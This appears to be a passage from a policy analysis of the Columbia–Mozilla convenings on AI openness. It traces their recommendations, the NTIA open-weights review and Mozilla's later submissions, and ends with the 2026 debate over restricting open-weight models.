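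Another problem with measuring only the added risk is that each release in a series can look acceptable while the total risk grows, because a new model adds little once an open model of similar strength is available. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that a comparison on the day of release cannot establish how much harm will follow, because users can weaken the model's protections later. It also notes that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with existing alternatives.

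That framework recommends the most intensive testing for open models that surpass the most capable closed models. GLM-5.3 was behind those models, so it would not have qualified for that testing. It would be better to decide which models need it by what they can do without their safeguards, regardless of how they compare with closed models.

Marginal risk is still the right thing to measure, but it no longer provides a general defence of open release. François and colleagues welcome that open models perform nearly as well as closed ones, which makes them more useful. This performance also makes removing their safeguards more serious.

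### Paris, ROOST and Current AI

Before the meeting, François and colleagues promised that its results would "directly shape the agenda and actions" of the Paris summit. The proceedings make the weaker claim that the results "informed relevant parts" of it. The convening probably had some influence, given its French sponsorship and the officials who attended, but the proceedings do not name a summit decision that came from it. Bdeir and colleagues published a summary of the agenda in December 2024, before the summit, and the full proceedings appeared four months after the summit.

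The link to ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools) is stronger. According to the proceedings, after the background research Columbia and Mozilla launched this organisation to build and maintain open source safety tools. Its plans include software for matching known abuse images and for reviewing and reporting harmful material, which fits the gaps in child safety that the working group found. The proceedings list two participants, Juliet Shen and Chris DiBona, as affiliated with ROOST. This does not prove that the convening caused the launch, since the hosts may already have been planning it.

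The evidence linking Current AI, an organisation that supports public-interest AI, to the convening is limited to personnel. Bdeir, who helped organise both convenings, now works there, and Columbia IGP names Current AI among the institutions behind the 2026 journal article. Neither fact shows that the convening helped create the organisation.

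## What did the work recommend to policymakers, and how has Mozilla used it?

A month after the first convening, Mozilla published a Policy Readout with 13 recommendations for governments. It came out on 27 March 2024, the deadline for comments on a US government inquiry into open models. Mozilla cited the convening in most of its policy submissions that year, but rarely afterwards.

### Thirteen recommendations

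Tiwari, then at Mozilla, wrote the Readout. Kevin Klyman, Madhulika Srikumar and the OSI's Stefano Maffulli reviewed it.

| Group | Recommendations | Support reported in the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | Standard definitions; transparency; competition and research funding; access to computing power | None stated |
| Risks | Risk assessments; independent audits; privacy law; liability; international standards | "The gathering stressed" all of these except privacy law |
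| Industrial policy | Public research funding; education; intellectual property and open licensing; public engagement | "Many participants" backed all of these except public engagement |

Tiwari uses the word "consensus" only for the idea that openness has several dimensions and that people should consider each part of an AI system separately. Participants also agreed on ten benefits of openness, such as reproducible research and lower costs. Tiwari does not claim consensus on any of the 13 recommendations, and gives no vote counts or dissenting views, so a legislator cannot tell, for example, whether the participating companies supported legally required risk assessments.

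### Definitions and computing power

Tiwari wants governments to support standard definitions of openness that cover access, use, modification and distribution, and thinks the process of defining it should be "driven by the openness community". This goes further than the framework paper, which sets no threshold for calling a system open. Lawmakers need a threshold because a law that exempts open developers from some duty has to specify who qualifies. But the openness community includes companies that would benefit from such an exemption, so regulators and critics of open release should also have a say in the definition.

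The Readout recommends public investment in supercomputing centres and partnerships between governments and companies to widen access to cloud services. Tiwari warns that this spending should not entrench the companies that already dominate the cloud market. Public supercomputers fit that aim better than the partnerships, which would probably entrench those companies because they have most of the capacity to offer.

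### Assessments, audits and liability

The hosts are enthusiastic about openness, but Tiwari still calls for laws that require a risk assessment before "certain AI applications" come into wide use. The assessments would cover privacy, security, safety and human rights, and regulators would have the power to review them.

Governments should also encourage a standard method for independent audits and for red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Tiwari expects these audits to begin as voluntary national schemes, and wants countries to coordinate them and eventually make them binding. The model is the EU's AI Act, the only law named in the 13 recommendations.

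Tiwari wants liability law to distinguish the responsibilities of those who develop an AI system from the responsibilities of those who deploy it. For example, a group of volunteers might publish a model, which a start-up fine-tunes to summarise medical notes and sells to a hospital. If a faulty summary harmed a patient, the volunteers, the start-up and the hospital would each have different duties. The Readout does not explain what those duties should be. A sensible rule would put most of the responsibility on the start-up and the hospital, because they knew what the model would be used for and could test it for that use.

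Most of the recommendations are too vague to turn into law. Tiwari does not specify which applications would need an assessment or how large a developer must be before the duty applies. The reviewing body could be an existing regulator or a new one.

The vagueness matters most for small developers. Because the assessments apply to applications, someone who only publishes weights might escape them, but a small company that builds a product on those weights would not. Large companies can spread the cost of lawyers and auditors over many customers. Mozilla made a similar complaint later in 2024, when it objected in *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* that draft guidance from the US AI Safety Institute put a "disproportionate burden" on everyone except a handful of very large AI companies. The Readout includes no exemption or financial help that would prevent the same problem.

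### Weighing the release of weights and datasets

The Readout includes a table of the benefits and drawbacks of opening each part of an AI system. For model weights, the benefits include adapting a model to other languages and cultures, testing it independently, and researching how models work internally. The drawbacks are that someone could maliciously alter the weights or use the model without authorisation.

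Open datasets let outsiders look for bias and understand what a model has specialised in, but they can also expose personal information or spread harmful material.

The entry on datasets is more useful than the one on weights because developers can act on it. They can check a dataset for personal information before release, and publish only a description if the risk is too high. The entry on weights leaves out the critics' main worry, that nobody can recall a released model. It also omits cyberattacks and weapons, and it lists "unauthorised use" as a danger, which is odd for a model that anyone may download.

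The table lists considerations without estimating how likely or serious they are. The Readout also does not mention marginal risk, although Mozilla had reported earlier that month that participants saw it as a promising way to assess open systems. The Readout explains each of its ten benefits under a separate heading but lists the drawbacks of openness as short entries in one column.

### The US inquiry into open weights

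In October 2023, President Biden ordered a review of powerful AI models with widely available weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, was responsible for the review and asked for public comments in February 2024.

Supporters of open models had reason to worry about the outcome. The Open Source Initiative's *Civil Society Letter on Openness for NTIA Process* (2024) quotes Commerce official Alan Estevez as saying in December 2023 that his team was discussing large language models. It also cites a press report that the department was considering export restrictions on general-purpose AI programs.

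Mozilla and the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, organised this letter, and nearly 50 people and organisations signed it. The signatories asked the department to compare open models with closed ones and to regulate uses of AI instead of the publication of models. Mozilla (2024) announced the letter on 25 March and submitted its own comment two days later. The announcement said the comment would highlight "key findings" from the convening, and the framework paper confirms that the comment refers to it. Mozilla also offered the two readouts as a resource for the inquiry.

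NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), published in July, recommended no immediate restrictions. The agency found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions were justified or that they never would be. It proposed a continuing process instead:

1. **Collect evidence** through research, audits and disclosures about both open and closed models.
2. **Evaluate it**, partly by measuring how long open models take to match the abilities of closed ones.
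3. **Act on it** if necessary, for example by restricting access to a model.

NTIA described openness as a spectrum that covers weights, code, data and documentation, and judged open models by their marginal risk. Both ideas match what Mozilla said came out of the convening. Mozilla welcomed both in *NTIA Affirms the Importance of Openness in AI*, where it wrote that NTIA "has heard these concerns" but did not mention the convening.

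The similarity is weak evidence that Mozilla influenced NTIA. NTIA received 332 comments and held two public events, and it based its findings "in large part" on that feedback. Solaiman had already described a gradient of release in 2023, and Kapoor and colleagues had published their method for assessing marginal risk just before the convening. Mozilla probably helped reinforce these ideas, but NTIA could easily have reached the same conclusions without Mozilla's work.

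NTIA also acknowledged a weakness in its plan, because evidence that justifies a restriction might arrive only after developers have built or released models with the dangerous ability. The release of GLM-5.3 in 2026 showed how serious this weakness is. The government needs to test models before release as well as monitor them afterwards.

### Mozilla's other submissions

In 2024, after the NTIA report came out, Mozilla also drew on the convening when it endorsed a new draft of the OSI's definition of open source AI. Mozilla's *Celebrating an important step forward for open source AI* cites the convening twice and credits the draft with looking beyond weights to other components, documentation and licensing "as outlined in the Columbia Convening". The OSI may not have got the idea there, since it took its list of components from the Model Openness Framework. Mozilla called the OSI's yes-or-no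 test one of several approaches, which let it support both that test and the Columbia framework.

In its comments to the AI Safety Institute, Mozilla mentions the convening only as an example of its experience. It also asks for "gradients of access", running from a chat interface to a local download, with the risks of each step. These gradients are closer to Solaiman's scale than to the Columbia framework.

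In October 2024, Mozilla commented on a plan by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control agency, to require developers of the most advanced models to report their activities and plans. Mozilla (2024) mentioned the convening, linked to the framework paper and noted that developers release models with varying degrees of openness. It asked what the rule would require of an American who contributes to a large open project in their free time, without knowing who started it or what is planned. Lawmakers would need to answer the same question before writing the liability law that Tiwari recommended. Mozilla also repeated its opposition to export controls on open models.

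Mozilla used the framework most in a November 2024 submission to the Department of Energy about a programme to develop AI for science and security. Mozilla (2024) cites the framework paper as grounds for openness across the whole model stack. It recommends that the department publish its models under terms that meet the OSI's definition "at a minimum", and ideally release the training data too. It also states that open source AI "means more than freely downloadable model weights". An official could act on this advice because it names the components to release.

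Mozilla's main policy announcements of 2025 resemble the Readout but do not cite the convening:

- **US AI Action Plan, March 2025.** Mozilla (2025) asked the White House to fund public computing resources and to avoid export controls on open models. MLex's *Mozilla calls for strong federal AI rules, open-source investment* (2025) reports that the submission also called for strong federal legislation on AI.
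- **US policy priorities, March 2025.** Mozilla (2025) wanted the government to use its purchasing power to support open source AI and to reaffirm NTIA's position on open models.
- **EU AI Act, August 2025.** Mozilla's *The EU's AI Act at One Year* (2025) introduces a guide, written with Hugging Face and the Linux Foundation, that helps open source developers work out their duties and exemptions. Mozilla also criticised the EU's template for summaries of training data, which it said fell short in many respects.
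- **Letter to European leaders, November 2025.** Mozilla's *Harnessing open source AI to advance digital sovereignty* (2025) asks for easier public procurement, funding, data and training. It also asks governments to reserve capacity for open source AI in publicly funded computing centres, which is more precise than anything in the Readout on computing power.

These similarities do not prove that the convening shaped Mozilla's positions, because Mozilla already held some of them. Mozilla's *Openness and AI* was written while EU legislators were still working on the AI Act, so it probably predates the convening. It asks them to limit special treatment to technologies whose licences fit the OSI's definition of open source, and to list in the law the minimum set of components a developer must release to qualify. The Readout's request for standard definitions is a less specific version of this.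 The convening may have given Mozilla more allies and better vocabulary for policies it already favoured.

### The debate over a ban

By July 2026, the US government was considering new restrictions on open-weight models. The Open Source Initiative's *Why Openness Matters More Than Ever* (2026) describes possible trade block-lists and executive orders. Chinese models appear to have been the main concern. Fortune (2026) reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, used his first post on X to oppose a potential ban. He shared an open letter dated 24 July.

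Mozilla was among the first 25 signatories of Nvidia's letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories by 2 August. The longer list in Microsoft's version of the letter (2026) includes OpenAI, Google and Amazon, but not Anthropic.

The signatories acknowledge that developers lose control of weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They ask the government to widen access to computing power, invest in shared datasets and tools, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models.

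The letter does not cite the convening. Like the Readout, it calls for public investment and access to computing power, but it has no counterpart to the Readout's required risk assessments, binding audits or liability rules, although open models had become much more capable since 2024. A letter that hundreds of companies must agree on will naturally leave out duties for them. Even so, by signing it, Mozilla endorsed the part of the 2024 programme that was easiest for industry to accept.

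Columbia IGP misreads the letter's call for "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" as the signatories' alternative to restrictions on open models. The call concerns unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models, not the risks of open ones. The signatories contrast these efforts with distillation, the practice of using one model's outputs to train another, which they defend as legitimate.

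In *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, Mozilla's chief technology officer, Krikorian (2026), explains that Mozilla signed the letter because it supports the claim that openness can be a path to safety, though it does not always agree with the other signatories. Closed developers can cut off users who misuse their models, but Krikorian argues that they can do this only to their own customers. Anyone else can use one of the two million open models on Hugging Face, and most labs that release leading open-weight models are outside Washington's reach.

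Krikorian is right that the US government cannot withdraw models that people have already downloaded, but withholding future weights could still hinder attackers. If no open model could carry out a particular attack, an attacker would have to use a closed model under its provider's supervision, or settle for a weaker one. His point about foreign labs is stronger, because a rule that binds only American companies would leave Chinese models available to attackers.

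Krikorian also shifts attention to the "agentic harness", the software around a model that controls what it can access, remember and do. The same model can run a scam call centre or a medical advice line, depending on this software. His argument fits the convening's view that people should judge the whole system, although he does not cite it.

In September, Mozilla reported that Washington had "debated a ban and declined it". The letter may have contributed to that decision, given how many large companies signed it, but nothing suggests that the convening did.

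Some American companies were also releasing more open models. In *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, Nolan (2026) reported on 10 August that Meta had done so while its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that US restrictions helped foreign labs. A month later, the Open Source Initiative's *We Must Open the Frontier* (2026) backed calls for more American open models.

Surman brought the convening back into the debate that August, in his Mozilla post about the journal version of the framework. He complained that much of the policy debate "treats open source AI as a monolith", when the details of what developers share determine whether openness delivers its promised benefits. He offered the framework as a common vocabulary for regulators and developers. The post is the most direct link between the convening and Mozilla's policy work in 2026, but it does not propose any particular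 rule. Using the framework to describe GLM-5.3 accurately would not settle whether a regulator should restrict it.

### What Mozilla now counts as open

Mozilla did not follow its own vocabulary very closely in *The State of Open Source AI*, which it launched ten days before the July letter. The report's September edition uses "open" to mean that people can download the weights, unless it states otherwise. The framework paper had warned against a narrow focus on weights, and Mozilla had told the Department of Energy that open source AI meant more than weights.

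The choice of definition affects the main findings. When Mozilla (2026) announced the first edition, it said that "open source AI" had "crossed a threshold": open models were within 3% of the best closed ones in performance and handled about a third of real-world AI use, but earned only 4% of the revenue. These figures describe models with downloadable weights. None of the sixteen notable releases in Mozilla's comparison supplied the data information that the OSI requires, so the figures are not evidence that open source AI, as the OSI defines it, has caught up.

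There is a practical case for Mozilla's usage. Its sources for performance and market share sort models by whether their weights are available, and a stricter definition would have left very few leading models to measure. The September edition also says plainly that open weights do not mean open source, though someone who sees only the title or the announcement could be misled.

Downloadable weights are enough for some of the benefits Mozilla advertises, such as running a model on one's own machines and avoiding dependence on a single supplier. Other benefits, such as checking what a model learned from, require information about the training data. In Mozilla's survey, 79% of developers used open models, but only 51% had put one into production, compared with 63% for closed models. Mozilla attributes the difference to a lack of tools and infrastructure.

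Some releases are more complete. The introduction to the September edition praises a Swiss public consortium that published its model's weights, data and training code. Mozilla could have applied the Columbia framework by reporting results for such models separately from those that offer only weights. Policymakers could then have seen how far the most open models lag behind, and therefore where public money for datasets and computing power would help most.
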